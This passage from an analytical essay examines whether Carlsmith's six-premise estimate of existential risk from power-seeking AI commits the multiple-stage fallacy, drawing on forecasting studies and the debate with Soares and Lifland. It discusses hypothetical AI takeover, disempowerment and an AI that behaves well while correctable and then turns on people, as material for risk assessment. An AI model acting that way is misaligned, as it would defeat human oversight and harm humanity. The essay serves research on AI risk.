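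If the first event happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent. That is far below the other side's 25 per cent, but it could be a full update or less than half of one, depending on how much credence the sceptic gave the other side to begin with. The median sceptic gave the event a 1 per cent chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25 per cent, so it would raise the odds on the concerned group's view by a factor of about 25. A sceptic who starts at 0.1 per cent can have at most a 0.4 per cent credence in a view that puts the risk at 25 per cent. With that credence, the event should raise their estimate to about 2.3 per cent. With a credence of 0.16 per cent, it should raise it to 1.0 per cent, which is what the median sceptic said.

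The concerned participants disagreed even about the direction of the update. Some would worry more if testers found these abilities, because dangerous AI would be arriving sooner, while others would worry less, because the tests would have caught the problem in time. One wrote that the finding would improve the chance of an adequate policy response but shorten the time available, and did not know which effect would be larger. A critic who says that people update too little on alarming premises has to show that the correct update is upwards, and some of the concerned participants thought it was downwards.

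Participants could read the question as asking only about an event's causal effects, or about its evidential effects too. Rosenberg and colleagues thought, based on participants' written reasons, that most had included both. Anyone who left out the evidential effects would appear to have updated too little.

### Several events at once

Carlsmith's later premises require a forecaster to suppose several things together, which this study did not ask anyone to do. The Forecasting Research Institute says in a summary that its researchers don't know how people would update on combinations of events. The second study, *Conditional Trees* (2024), provides some evidence. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, and turned the warning signs the interviewees named into 75 forecasting questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters, who had all taken part in the earlier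 project, then estimated how the events in the most promising questions would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100.

The averages hide large differences between people. One event was AI systems stopping many people from voting, travelling or using their money by 2030. On average, the eight expected it to multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13. Nearly all of that came from one person, who would go from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The other seven would not change their estimates on average, and one of them would go down. The person who would go up to 10 per cent gave the event only a 0.5 per cent chance, so the answer was consistent, but it implied that half of their total risk of extinction lay in futures where this event had happened by 2030.

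Seven of the superforecasters then considered every combination of four events. The events were the restrictions on voting and travel, a judgement by experts that pathogens able to cause extinction would soon be feasible, more than a million unintended deaths from AI followed by an ineffective response, and the shutdown of an expensive AI system that had sought power. Each person estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The survey showed them the overall risk implied by their answers so they could check whether those answers were consistent.

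| What happens | Average risk of extinction from AI |
|---|---|
| None of the four events | About 0.3% |
| Not yet known | 0.94% |
| The pathogens and the deaths, whatever happens with the other two | 6.2% |
| All four events | About 10% |

When the superforecasters imagined all four alarming events together, their estimate of the risk rose about elevenfold, far less than if they had treated each event as a completely new reason for alarm. Multiplying the average increases for the separate events gives a factor of about 1,400, which would put the risk far above 100 per cent. The combined increase should be smaller than that, because the events overlap as evidence and a few large answers inflated the separate averages. The survey doesn't establish whether an elevenfold increase is too small. Even after all four events, the superforecasters would give extinction a lower probability than the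 17 per cent average that experts in the same study already gave it.

Two of the seven had raised their overall estimates since the main survey in July 2023, one from 0.1 to 0.4 per cent and the other from 1 to 4.2 per cent. McCaslin and colleagues suggested that events between the surveys, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios, might explain the increases. If the exercise was the reason, these two people had been overlooking most of the risk they saw after considering the combinations one by one. That would support the charge of updating too little, but the other five did not change their overall estimates.

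The two studies show that imagined updates vary with the person, the wording and possibly the time spent. But the charge against Carlsmith requires that such updates be too small on average, and researchers can establish that only by comparing them with what the same people think after the events have happened.

### What happens when a premise comes true

Carlsmith's first two premises allow a partial comparison. In 2021 he gave a 52 per cent chance that APS systems would become possible by 2070 and that there would be strong incentives to build them. In 2026 companies compete to sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so a reader may reasonably grant both premises, although it is harder to tell how accurately these systems understand what they could gain from power. With both premises at 100 per cent, Carlsmith's other four figures give

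0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9 per cent.

If those four figures were right in 2021, someone who has since learned only that the first two premises are true should now put the probability of catastrophe at 9.9 per cent. The rise from 5.1 per cent does not require them to change their mind about how dangerous AI is. A further rise could mean they had not fully imagined the first two premises being true, but it could also come from other news.

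Carlsmith's revision to more than 10 per cent in May 2022 shows how hard it is to tell these apart. If he had become almost certain of the first two premises, and so surer that APS systems were coming, a total of 10 per cent would leave the other four almost unchanged. If he still gave the first two 52 per cent, the other four would have to multiply to 19 per cent, about twice his original figure, and he would have become much more pessimistic about what happens after APS systems arrive.

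The arrival date also matters, because Carlsmith's premise is satisfied if APS systems become possible at any time up to 2070. His probabilities for the later premises are therefore averages over early and late arrivals. Suppose he had thought that a fifth of the arrivals would be early, and that alignment would be hard with a probability of 60 per cent if the systems arrived by 2030 and 35 per cent if they arrived later. These average to the 40 per cent he gave. If he then learned that the systems had arrived early, he should use 60 per cent, which raises the product from 9.9 to 14.8 per cent. A forecaster whose conditional probabilities had been perfect in 2021 would make this change, so a present-day estimate of 15 per cent would not by itself show that the original update was too small.

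Other news can have the opposite effect. During the eight weeks of the first study, the median estimate in the concerned group fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Six of the eleven lowered their estimates and none raised them, even though OpenAI had just released GPT-4, which one might expect to make powerful AI seem closer. Three of the six, including one who went from 60 to 30 per cent, gave the response of governments and the public as a reason. Someone who looked only at the change in their totals would wrongly conclude that progress in AI had reassured them.

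The arrival of powerful AI would also do little to settle the dispute between the two groups, because both expected it. The median sceptic gave a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 per cent. If a catastrophe requires such AI, its arrival alone would raise the sceptics' final median estimate of the risk from 0.12 to about 0.13 per cent and the concerned group's from 20 to about 23 per cent. The groups differed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

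In a better test, forecasters would record their conditional estimates in advance and, once an event had happened, say which other news had affected their view. McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their forecasters as the first questions are settled in 2030. Those questions concern early warning signs, so comparing the forecasters' earlier and later estimates could show whether people underestimate how much such signs would change their views. It would not directly test Carlsmith's 40 per cent for Disempowerment.

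## Moderate probabilities and the number of premises

A forecaster may hesitate to assign a later premise a probability of 99 per cent, even after fully imagining that the earlier premises have come true. This hesitation leads to the third error Yudkowsky describes, in which moderate probabilities for a long list of premises push the product towards zero. It can affect conditional probabilities as easily as unconditional ones.

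Suppose a claim deserves a probability of 90 per cent. A sceptic divides it into 24 smaller claims, all of which have to be true, and asks someone for the probability of each one given those before it. The person sees nothing much wrong with any of them and answers 95 per cent every time. The product is

0.95²⁴ = 29 per cent.

To get back to 90 per cent, the person would have to answer about 99.6 per cent every time. Answering 95 per cent overstates the risk that each claim is false about elevenfold, at 1 in 20 rather than about 1 in 230, even though the two answers differ by less than five percentage points.

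Anyone who refuses to go above a certain probability also puts a ceiling on the product, and the ceiling falls as the list grows.

| Highest probability the person will give | Ceiling with 3 premises | With 6 | With 10 | With 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% | 8% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% | 29% |
| 99% | 97% | 94% | 90% | 79% |

A preference for moderate probabilities can also make a product too high. If the right probability for each of six conditions is 10 per cent and a cautious person gives each 30 per cent, the product is 0.07 per cent instead of 0.0001 per cent. Moderate probabilities make an outcome look too unlikely only when the right conditional probabilities are high. Soares thinks they are high for Carlsmith's argument, but someone who expects alignment to be easy could suspect that the same preference made Carlsmith's 40 per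 cent for Alignment difficulty too high.

### Merging and splitting premises

Splitting a premise into parts doesn't change what has to happen, so it can't change a correct estimate. Suppose premise B is true exactly when two smaller claims, B₁ and B₂, are both true. Given an earlier premise A, the chain rule says that

P(B | A) = P(B₁ | A) × P(B₂ | A and B₁).

Replacing B with its two parts therefore leaves the overall product unchanged. Neither new factor can be lower than the old one, and after enough splits most of the factors have to be close to 100 per cent. Soares wrote in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that proper conditional probabilities should become so extreme that nobody could lower the total by dividing the claim further.

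Forecasters can use this to test themselves. After estimating the probability of each premise as listed, a forecaster merges two or three premises into one, or splits one into parts, and estimates the new set without looking at the first estimates. If the two products differ by more than rounding can explain, at least one set of estimates is wrong.

For example, a forecaster might split Carlsmith's Power-seeking premise, to which he gave 65 per cent, into three claims: that a deployed system meets a situation in which it would seek power, that it gets far enough to do serious harm, and that such harm adds up to more than $1 trillion. The three probabilities would have to average about 87 per cent to match Carlsmith's figure. A forecaster who gave each claim 75 per cent would get 42 per cent for the premise, and the estimate for the whole argument would drop from 5.1 to 3.3 per cent. The forecaster's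 numbers may be too low, or Carlsmith's 65 per cent may be too high because he overlooked one of the claims. To find out, the forecaster would have to say how each claim could fail. Carlsmith thought that expanding his argument in this way might well be valuable, because it could reveal conditions hidden inside his premises, but he did not attempt it.

The test works only if the old and new premises cover the same futures. Suppose someone adds a premise that all the damage comes from a single company's systems. The product should then fall, because it is now the probability of a narrower outcome. If catastrophe doesn't require that condition, the mistake is treating it as necessary, and assigning more extreme probabilities won't correct it.

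### Carlsmith's argument in three premises

Carlsmith restated his argument in three other ways in an appendix. The shorter version keeps Possibility and Alignment difficulty, drops Incentives, and merges the last three premises into the single premise that misaligned systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to an existential catastrophe. He also inverted the long and short versions so that each premise describes a way for things to go well.

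| Version | Probabilities, in order | Implied result |
|---|---|---|
| Six premises, all needed for catastrophe | 65, 80, 40, 65, 40, 95% | 5.14% chance of catastrophe |
| Three premises, all needed for catastrophe | 65, 35, 20% | 4.55% chance of catastrophe |
| Six premises, any one enough to avoid it | 35, 20, 60, 35, 60, 5% | 94.86% chance of avoiding it |
| Three premises, any one enough to avoid it | 35, 65, 80% | 95.45% chance of avoiding it |

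Carlsmith rounded these results to 5 and 95 per cent. The short version gives a slightly lower probability than the long one, even though it covers more futures. His last three premises multiply to 24.7 per cent, given strong incentives and hard alignment. The short version doesn't assume strong incentives, but his other figures imply that incentives are strong in 91 per cent of the futures in which alignment is hard. The merged premise should therefore have a probability of at least 0.91 × 24.7, or 22.6 per cent, but he gave it 20. He gave every figure to the nearest five points, so rounding can account for the gap.

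Carlsmith's answer holds when the premises are merged, but this is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't affect it, because he had tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions. He found the cross-checking somewhat helpful but doubted that it removed much bias, especially as he had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A stricter test would be to give the long version to some people and the short version to others, so that nobody could adjust one set of answers to fit the other.

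The positive versions had a different purpose. Carlsmith told Soares that people may think scepticism is virtuous and so give low probabilities to any claim. If so, they will give too low a probability to either "alignment will be hard" or "alignment will not be hard", whichever they are shown. Rewording the premises can expose this habit, but it doesn't change the effect of multiplying many moderate probabilities. If six claims have a 50 per cent chance each, and any one of them is enough for survival, the chance of survival is 63 in 64, which leaves the same 1 in 64 for catastrophe. Soares instead wanted Carlsmith to consider a list of things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

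Soares also suggested a simple explanation for Carlsmith's 5 per cent. If people who try to look "reasonably uncertain" give each of n stages about 50 per cent, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is roughly 1.5 per cent for six stages and 12.5 per cent for three. Carlsmith's figure falls between these, and Soares worried that the report's probabilities were mostly an effect of the method. He thought the three-stage version was somewhat better for this reason.

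Carlsmith replied that three stages were "pretty minimal". He thought even the intuitive argument contained at least two claims, that advanced AI will arrive and that everyone will die as a result, and that the difficulty of alignment was a further claim. Reasonable people can doubt each of the three for largely separate reasons. He therefore rejected the suggestion that a three-premise argument had been given extra steps to lower the final probability.

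That is a good answer to the charge of padding. It leaves open whether the three probabilities are too moderate, but the number of premises can't account for most of the disagreement. If Carlsmith had given each of the three premises 50 per cent, his result would have risen from about 5 to 12.5 per cent, still far below the 77 per cent that Soares got from the same three. Soares could object that 50 per cent is the kind of middling figure he was complaining about, but he would then have to use claims about AI and how people will handle it to explain why each premise deserves 85 or 95 per cent.

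Readers can also merge Carlsmith's last five premises into one, that a catastrophe occurs by 2070 if APS systems become possible. His figures imply a 7.9 per cent chance of this. A reader who finds each of the five figures sensible, but would have said 30 per cent if asked about the merged premise directly, has inconsistent views. Either some of the five figures are too low, or the reader reached 30 per cent by overlooking something that has to happen before a catastrophe.

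### A ten-step forecast

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) has a much longer list of premises. It was an entry in an essay competition run by Open Philanthropy, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do almost any economically valuable job for no more than a person would cost. The paper's forecast is about the arrival of a technology, not a catastrophe. It also sets a higher bar than Carlsmith's Possibility premise, since an APS system needs to outperform people only at some important tasks.

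| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the steps above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find good enough algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can acquire skills faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AI worker costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Capable robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| Factories and power stations expand enough to meet demand | 46% | 1.1% |
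| Regulation does not delay AGI past the deadline | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause such a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| A pandemic does not | 90% | 0.42% |
| An economic depression does not | 95% | 0.40% |

Readers soon raised the multiple-stage fallacy, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders recognised as a risk of their approach. They agreed that AI progress, running costs and the necessary growth in manufacturing are "massively correlated", but said their estimates already allowed for the correlation. The 46 per cent for factories and power stations, for example, assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded and that investors can see AGI coming. They would have given a much lower figure without those assumptions.

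This answers the complaint that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied unconditional probabilities, but their reply about confidence is less convincing. They argued that they were the humble party because their figures for the steps expressed doubt, and it was "precisely our uncertainty about the future which leads to a small product". A 0.4 per cent chance of AGI by 2043 is a 99.6 per cent chance of no AGI by 2043. Doubts about ten steps can justify that much confidence only if each step would still be doubtful after the earlier ones had succeeded. The paper's ten figures give the same product as ten steps at about 58 per cent each, which is not far from the 50 per cent that Soares warned about. Ten steps at 50 per cent would give 0.1 per cent.

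The last five steps together have a probability of 38 per cent. Even if all the technical and industrial conditions were on course to be met, there would still be a 62 per cent chance that regulation, AI itself, war, disease or depression would delay AGI past 2043. It is hard to judge whether this is reasonable. By the paper's figures, the first five steps come true in only about 1 per cent of futures, and then probably not long before the deadline. That leaves less time for something to go wrong afterwards, but a short delay would be enough to miss the date. A forecaster has to weigh both effects and avoid counting a war that destroys chip factories under both manufacturing and war.

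One commenter on the paper called the case "unnecessarily conjunctive" and compared it to a mistake about sums. Suppose there are five independent quantities, each distributed symmetrically around its average. Their total has a 50 per cent chance of being above average, but the chance that all five are is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Someone who needs only an above-average total but calculates the chance that all five are above average will underestimate the probability by a factor of sixteen. Using conditional probabilities doesn't fix this, because the calculation still requires all five to be above average when only the total needs to be.

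The comparison suits AI because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need less computing power, so chips can be fewer or more expensive. The paper's 16 per cent for running costs allowed for some of this by including the possibility that AI needs far less computation than a brain does, as the commenter acknowledged after reading that part more closely. The objection is stronger against the second step. The commenter expected AI to transform the economy well before it could learn as quickly as a person, since developers can run thousands of copies at once and pool what they learn. If that is right, AI could do most work without meeting the paper's requirement, and the 40 per cent lowers the product for no good reason.

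Allyn-Feuer and Sanders included this step because running many copies helps most when a computer can simulate the task and score the result, as it can with the game of Go. Self-driving cars had improved slowly because simulations are imperfect and companies have to collect much of the experience on real roads. They thought learning time would not have been an obstacle if AGI had existed in 2023, but that if it arrived in 2038, developers would have only a few years left to train it for nearly every job.

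In 2026 the first three steps look much more likely than they did to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. AI agents now complete long programming tasks and do original mathematics, so it is hard to defend a 40 per cent chance that nobody finds adequate algorithms by 2043. Developers train these systems on huge numbers of tasks in parallel, although skills that need practice in the physical world remain harder. The paper's cost estimate assumed that a brain performs up to about ten million operations each time a synapse fires. The commenter objected in 2023 that AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computing power this would imply. The same objection now applies to programming and mathematics. Robots have changed less and still do little of the world's physical work, and nobody yet knows whether a war or a depression will intervene before 2043.

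Raising the first three steps to 100 per cent and leaving the other seven alone gives 10.4 per cent, 26 times the original answer. The other seven should probably rise too, because early success leaves more time to build robots and factories and to recover from a delay. With 80 per cent for robots, 75 for factories and power, and 70 for avoiding all five kinds of delay, the result would be 42 per cent. Those three numbers are only an illustration, but none is extreme. News about a few steps can therefore change a ten-step product a hundredfold, once its effect on the other steps is included.

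### When a long list is right

Some outcomes do need many things to happen. A new drug has to pass several rounds of trials and then a regulator's review, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. A company that multiplies the success rates for each round gets a low number because the chance of success is low. If it merged the rounds into a single question and got a much higher answer, that answer would probably be wrong.

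Carlsmith argued that arguments have some degree of "true conjunctiveness", which a good list of premises reveals without adding to it. Besides the lottery winner struck by lightning, he mentioned detailed forecasts of how a technology will develop over the next five years, made by people with no control over it. Such a forecast can sound like a single story even though each detail could easily turn out differently, and listing the details separately makes the risk of error visible.

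To decide whether a condition belongs on a list, a forecaster can ask whether the outcome could happen without it. The commenter, for example, thought AI could transform the economy without learning as fast as people. The forecaster can also ask whether someone who had just learned that all the earlier conditions were met would still have real doubts about this one. If not, the forecaster should either give it a probability of about 99 per cent or merge it with a neighbouring condition.

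A figure of 99 per cent needs support of its own. The rule behind Silver's revised estimate of 10 to 12 per cent would give that figure only after 98 successes in a row, and no premise about AI catastrophe has a record like that. A very high conditional probability can still be reasonable when the earlier premises nearly guarantee the next one. If AI systems have permanently disempowered humanity by seeking power, they have almost certainly also done more than a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who put Disempowerment before Power-seeking on Carlsmith's list could therefore give Power-seeking 99 per cent or more. Disempowerment would then have a probability of about 26 per cent given the first three premises, which is the product of the old 65 and 40. The total would stay the same, but nearly all of the doubt previously divided between the two premises would now be about Disempowerment.

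Assigning premises 99 per cent out of habit, to avoid looking timid, creates the opposite error. Ten premises at 99 per cent give a product of about 90 per cent. If each premise should have been given 90 per cent, the correct product is about 35 per cent.

In the earlier example with a shared factor, H, the conditional probabilities levelled off at 0.90 because each premise had a separate 10 per cent risk of failing even when H was almost certain. A seventh premise of the same kind would correctly cut the product by another tenth, because it would add a new way for the outcome to fail. A longer list of premises about AI should likewise lower the product if the later ones carry separate risks, but should hardly change it if they mostly restate what the earlier ones imply, since their conditional probabilities should then be close to 100 per cent.

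## Other routes to catastrophe, and the premises of survival

A forecaster can judge every premise on a list correctly and still underestimate the risk, because a catastrophe might happen even if one of the premises is false. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky listed overlooking this possibility as one of three errors and wrote that he had often seen it.

Call the catastrophe C, and let L be the claim that every premise on the list is true. Either L is true or it isn't, so the law of total probability gives

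P(C) = P(L) × P(C | L) + P(not L) × P(C | not L).

If all six of Carlsmith's premises are true, an existential catastrophe has happened, so P(C | L) is 1 and the first term is the product of the six credences, 5.1 per cent. The second term can't be negative, so this product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe for someone who accepts those credences. If some of them are too high, the right probability could be below 5.1 per cent.

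Carlsmith called his result a lower bound for this reason, and would have added one or two percentage points for the second term. His credences leave a 94.9 per cent chance that at least one premise is false, so that addition implies only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of catastrophe in that case. If that chance were 10 per cent, the total would be 14.6 per cent, nearly three times the product.

The allowance covers only catastrophes that AI systems cause by seeking power before 2070. Carlsmith left out cases in which AI gives dangerous power to the wrong people, or fails disastrously without seeking power. Someone estimating the total risk from AI would have to add those separately.

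### Which premises a catastrophe could skip

For each premise, the table lists the chance that it is the first to fail, calculated earlier from Carlsmith's credences, and the routes to catastrophe that would remain if it did. These routes include the three examples Carlsmith gave.

| First premise to fail | Chance | How power-seeking AI could still cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 35% | Systems that fall short of the APS definition seek power |
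| Incentives | 13% | Someone builds APS systems anyway, for example out of scientific curiosity |
| Alignment difficulty | 31.2% | Someone deploys a misaligned system by accident, although it was not attractive to deploy |
| Power-seeking | 7.3% | Almost no way, since a takeover would do more than $1 trillion of damage |
| Disempowerment | 8.1% | Almost no way |
| Catastrophe | 0.3% | None, by definition |

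Carlsmith thought the missing part was small because nearly every story of an AI takeover includes the last three premises. He also considered Possibility a fairly minimal requirement, since a system that can't plan or understand power has little reason to seek it. That leaves Incentives and Alignment difficulty, one of which is the first premise to fail in 44 per cent of futures. If the whole allowance belongs to those futures, the probability of catastrophe in them is between 2 and 5 per cent.

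In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith told Soares that he did not think the routes to catastrophe his argument missed came close to making up half of the total risk. If they made up half, the total would be 10.3 per cent. They would have to make up 93 per cent for the total to reach the 77 per cent that Soares calculated.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) agrees that the gap is small. Six premises can be true or false in 64 combinations, but most of these add almost nothing to the gap because a catastrophe would usually mean that the premises were true. This agreement is some evidence that the gap is small, since the post otherwise argues that estimates like Carlsmith's are too low, mostly because of their conditional probabilities. The post makes an exception for Alignment difficulty, because humanity might lose control to a large network of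 AI systems that behaves like an agent with its own goals, even though each system is aligned.

There is another reason to think Carlsmith allowed too little for this premise. It requires that aligned systems be *much* harder to build than misaligned ones that people would want to deploy, so it is false if they are only somewhat harder. Carlsmith's later credences give catastrophe a 24.7 per cent probability when the premise is true. The risk should not drop to almost nothing just below the threshold, especially as he expected many developers to be able to build APS systems eventually, some of them much less careful than others. If catastrophe had a 10 per cent probability in the futures where this premise is the first to fail, those futures would add 3.1 percentage points, more than his whole allowance, and bring the total to 8.3 per cent.

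### The argument over strong incentives

The best-known attack on a single premise concerns Incentives. In August 2025 Yudkowsky ridiculed Carlsmith's estimate for including only "an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". He was commenting on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris.

Shlegeris and another commenter corrected Yudkowsky. Carlsmith had assigned a probability of 80 per cent to there being *strong incentives* to build APS systems once they were possible. People might try to build something without strong incentives, and "APS system" is a narrower category than "agentic AI". Yudkowsky accepted the correction.

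The other commenter would have given the premise about 90 per cent, or perhaps 95, and was sure that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a powerful APS system. The commenter's remaining doubt was about timing, because some other design might do the same work better by the time developers can build APS systems, and strong incentives might appear only after those other systems had replaced human intellectual labour. A third participant thought 90 per cent was far too low and offered to bet, suggesting that spending of more than $1 billion a year should count as a strong incentive. Carlsmith had not named a sum, so the two were arguing partly about what his premise meant.

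The commenter who corrected Yudkowsky still agreed with him that Carlsmith had committed the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that AI could easily take over without strong incentives to build APS systems. But the incentives premise, which Yudkowsky targeted, can account for very little of the disagreement. Raising it to 90 per cent takes the product from 5.1 to 5.8 per cent, and removing it gives 6.4 per cent, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. Including the omitted route would add at most the same amount, unless a catastrophe is *more* likely without strong incentives than with them.

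### A precedent in the philosophy of religion

Philosophers of religion have had the same argument about omitted routes. In *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga estimated the probability of the central Christian doctrines by multiplying probabilities along a chain from the existence of God, through a revelation and the resurrection of Jesus, to the truth of the doctrines. He called the shrinking of the product "dwindling probabilities". Richard Swinburne replied in *Response to Plantinga’s Argument from “Dwindling Probabilities”* (2004) that the doctrines could be true even if some links in the chain were false, so the probabilities of the other routes have to be added. Plantinga had acknowledged this by writing "equal to or greater than", but had taken it no further. Swinburne also noted that some links, such as the resurrection, are themselves among the doctrines, so no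 route can avoid them, just as hardly any route to an AI catastrophe can avoid Disempowerment. Timothy and Lydia McGrew make the point about omitted routes only in a footnote to *A Cumulative Case for the Resurrection of Jesus*. Their main objection is that Plantinga fixed a probability for the existence of God before considering the historical evidence for the resurrection. If that evidence is strong, it would raise the probability that God exists.

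### A list of things that must go right

Soares had a more far-reaching complaint than a few missing routes. Carlsmith had listed what must happen for humanity to lose control, but Soares thought that survival also needs several things to go right, and that the side with the longer list of requirements tends to come out looking improbable. He gave an example of a list for survival:

1. Humanity has at least 20 years to prepare.
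2. The technical problem of alignment turns out to be pretty easy.
3. AI researchers take alignment seriously and deal with it competently.

Someone trying to look suitably uncertain might assign these premises probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares said these were not his own numbers. He wanted to show how easily the method produces a pessimistic estimate when the premises listed are those needed for survival.

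Carlsmith's positively worded versions do not answer this, because any one of their premises is enough for humanity to avoid catastrophe. Soares asked forecasters to take on the harder task of listing the requirements for catastrophe and for survival, estimating both, and then making the two results agree.

Humanity might survive even if one of Soares's three conditions fails, so 22.5 per cent is a lower bound on survival, just as 5.1 per cent is a lower bound on catastrophe. If we assume for simplicity that humanity either survives or suffers an existential catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe lies between 5.1 and 77.5 per cent. By the law of total probability, a forecaster who reconciles the two estimates by choosing a figure in that range is also committed to a probability of catastrophe in the futures that neither list covers.

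| Total probability of catastrophe | Catastrophe, if one of Carlsmith's premises fails | Survival, if one of Soares's conditions fails |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2% | 91% |
| 20% | 16% | 74% |
| 50% | 47% | 35% |
| 77% | 76% | 1% |

A forecaster who accepts both sets of numbers and a total of 7 per cent must believe that humanity would very probably survive even if one of Soares's conditions failed. If the total is 77 per cent, the forecaster must believe that each of Soares's conditions is practically indispensable and that a catastrophe would probably happen even if one of Carlsmith's premises were false.

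The simplification matters, though, because Soares's list was about people being alive in 2070. Carlsmith would almost certainly count it as a catastrophe if people were still alive but had permanently lost control of their future. Two lists have to be about the same outcome before they can be reconciled.

Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but thought the answer would depend mainly on whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. He wrote that the probability of this "pretty clearly shouldn't be 100%". For example, humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. He also found it hard to say what it would mean to assign a probability to all three being needed. One can avoid that difficulty by asking how likely survival is if a particular condition fails, which is an ordinary conditional probability.

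Carlsmith's objection matters more now than it did in 2021, when Soares proposed the list. If the first condition were strictly necessary, a reader who now expects AI to be capable of taking over well before 2041 would have to give up all hope of survival.

The two accounts conflict most over what happens if alignment is hard. Soares's example leaves no chance of survival in that case. Carlsmith's later premises imply a 75 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe even when APS systems are possible, the incentives are strong and alignment is difficult, because he gave considerable weight to people holding back or correcting their mistakes. Soares's off-the-cuff figures for the same premises imply a chance of about 10 per cent. Rearranging the premises cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about how people would respond to dangerous AI.

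### Whether survival is conjunctive

Carlsmith answered that some arguments, like his prediction about the lottery winner, really do have many separate requirements, and others don't. Soares agreed but thought that survival also has many requirements. He argued that Carlsmith had pushed up its probability by treating it as something that any one of several developments could secure. A forecaster could avoid this by giving extreme enough conditional probabilities, but Soares saw no sign that Carlsmith had done so.

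Carlsmith's last three premises come close to being necessary for a takeover, whereas humanity could plausibly survive even if any one of Soares's conditions failed. Carlsmith's product is therefore a tighter lower bound, though his credences could still be wrong.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, suggested a requirement that is harder to avoid. Humanity has to reach a situation in which nobody will deploy an AI system that disempowers it, and then stay there. Lifland compared this to a strategy board game, where good players seek positions that give them a lasting advantage. One such position might involve slowing the development of larger AI systems, using safer AI to detect dangerous systems, and doing much more alignment research.

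He thought that asking people how likely a catastrophe is, instead of how likely humanity is to reach such a position, biases their answers downwards in two ways. They picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and forget how many developers there may be. They are also reluctant to give a premise a very high probability, even when the number of developers would justify it. If 50 developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance of deploying a system that takes over, the probability that at least one does so is 64 per cent, even though a reader asked about any single developer would see little risk.

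Carlsmith replied that a forecast of humanity's chances of reaching a good future would have to cover far more than his report did, including people misusing well-behaved AI, disappointing outcomes without an obvious catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that it matters whether humanity reaches a point where no one deploys such systems, and said he could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that risks unrelated to AI were outside the report's scope, but maintained that one could still ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

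Lifland's own estimates suggest that the framing and the missing routes matter less than the conditional probabilities. He gave Carlsmith's six premises 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent, for a product of 30 per cent. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way at about 35 to 40 per cent. The listed route therefore made up at least three-quarters of his total, even though he thought the list misleading. He and Carlsmith gave the same figures for the first and last premises, so the whole difference between his 30 per cent and Carlsmith's 5 per cent comes from the middle four.

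### When the routes to failure are linked

The example with 50 developers assumes that their failures are independent. Carlsmith noted that they may not be, because the difficulty of aligning AI affects every developer. When any one of several failures could cause a catastrophe, positive dependence between them lowers the chance that at least one happens, as with the alternative techniques in a cyberattack.

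Suppose there are three routes to catastrophe and any one of them is enough. There is a 25 per cent chance that AI developers are careless, in which case each route has a 65 per cent chance of happening. If they are careful, each has a 5 per cent chance. The routes are independent once we know which is the case. For someone who doesn't know, each route has an unconditional probability of

0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 20 per cent.

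If the routes were independent, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.8³, or 51.2 per cent, leaving a 48.8 per cent chance of catastrophe. The correct calculation uses the chance of each route given that humanity has avoided the earlier ones.

| Route | Chance that developers are careless, given the routes already avoided | Chance of this route | Running chance of survival | If the routes were independent |
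|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Second | 10.9% | 11.6% | 70.8% | 64.0% |
| Third | 4.3% | 7.6% | 65.4% | 51.2% |

The chance of catastrophe is 34.6 per cent rather than 48.8 per cent because each danger that humanity avoids is evidence that developers are careful, which makes the next one less likely. If we don't know how the three routes depend on each other, their 20 per cent figures are compatible with an overall chance of anywhere from 20 per cent, if the routes always happen together, to 60 per cent, if no two of them ever do.

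The same correction applies to Soares's example. More time to prepare would make it easier to solve alignment and to build a competent research culture. If 50, 75 and 60 per cent are unconditional probabilities, the chance of meeting all three conditions is therefore probably above their product, 22.5 per cent. A critic who corrects for dependence in the catastrophe list but not in the survival list will be too pessimistic.

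A fictional dialogue on LessWrong raises this objection against Yudkowsky's side of the debate. A pessimist called Doomimir argues that an AI may behave well while people can still correct it, then turn on them once it is too powerful to correct. He supposes that two dozen things change between the two periods. Even if developers foresee three-quarters of the changes, some of their solutions will fail at the first attempt, and the problems they did not foresee will remain.

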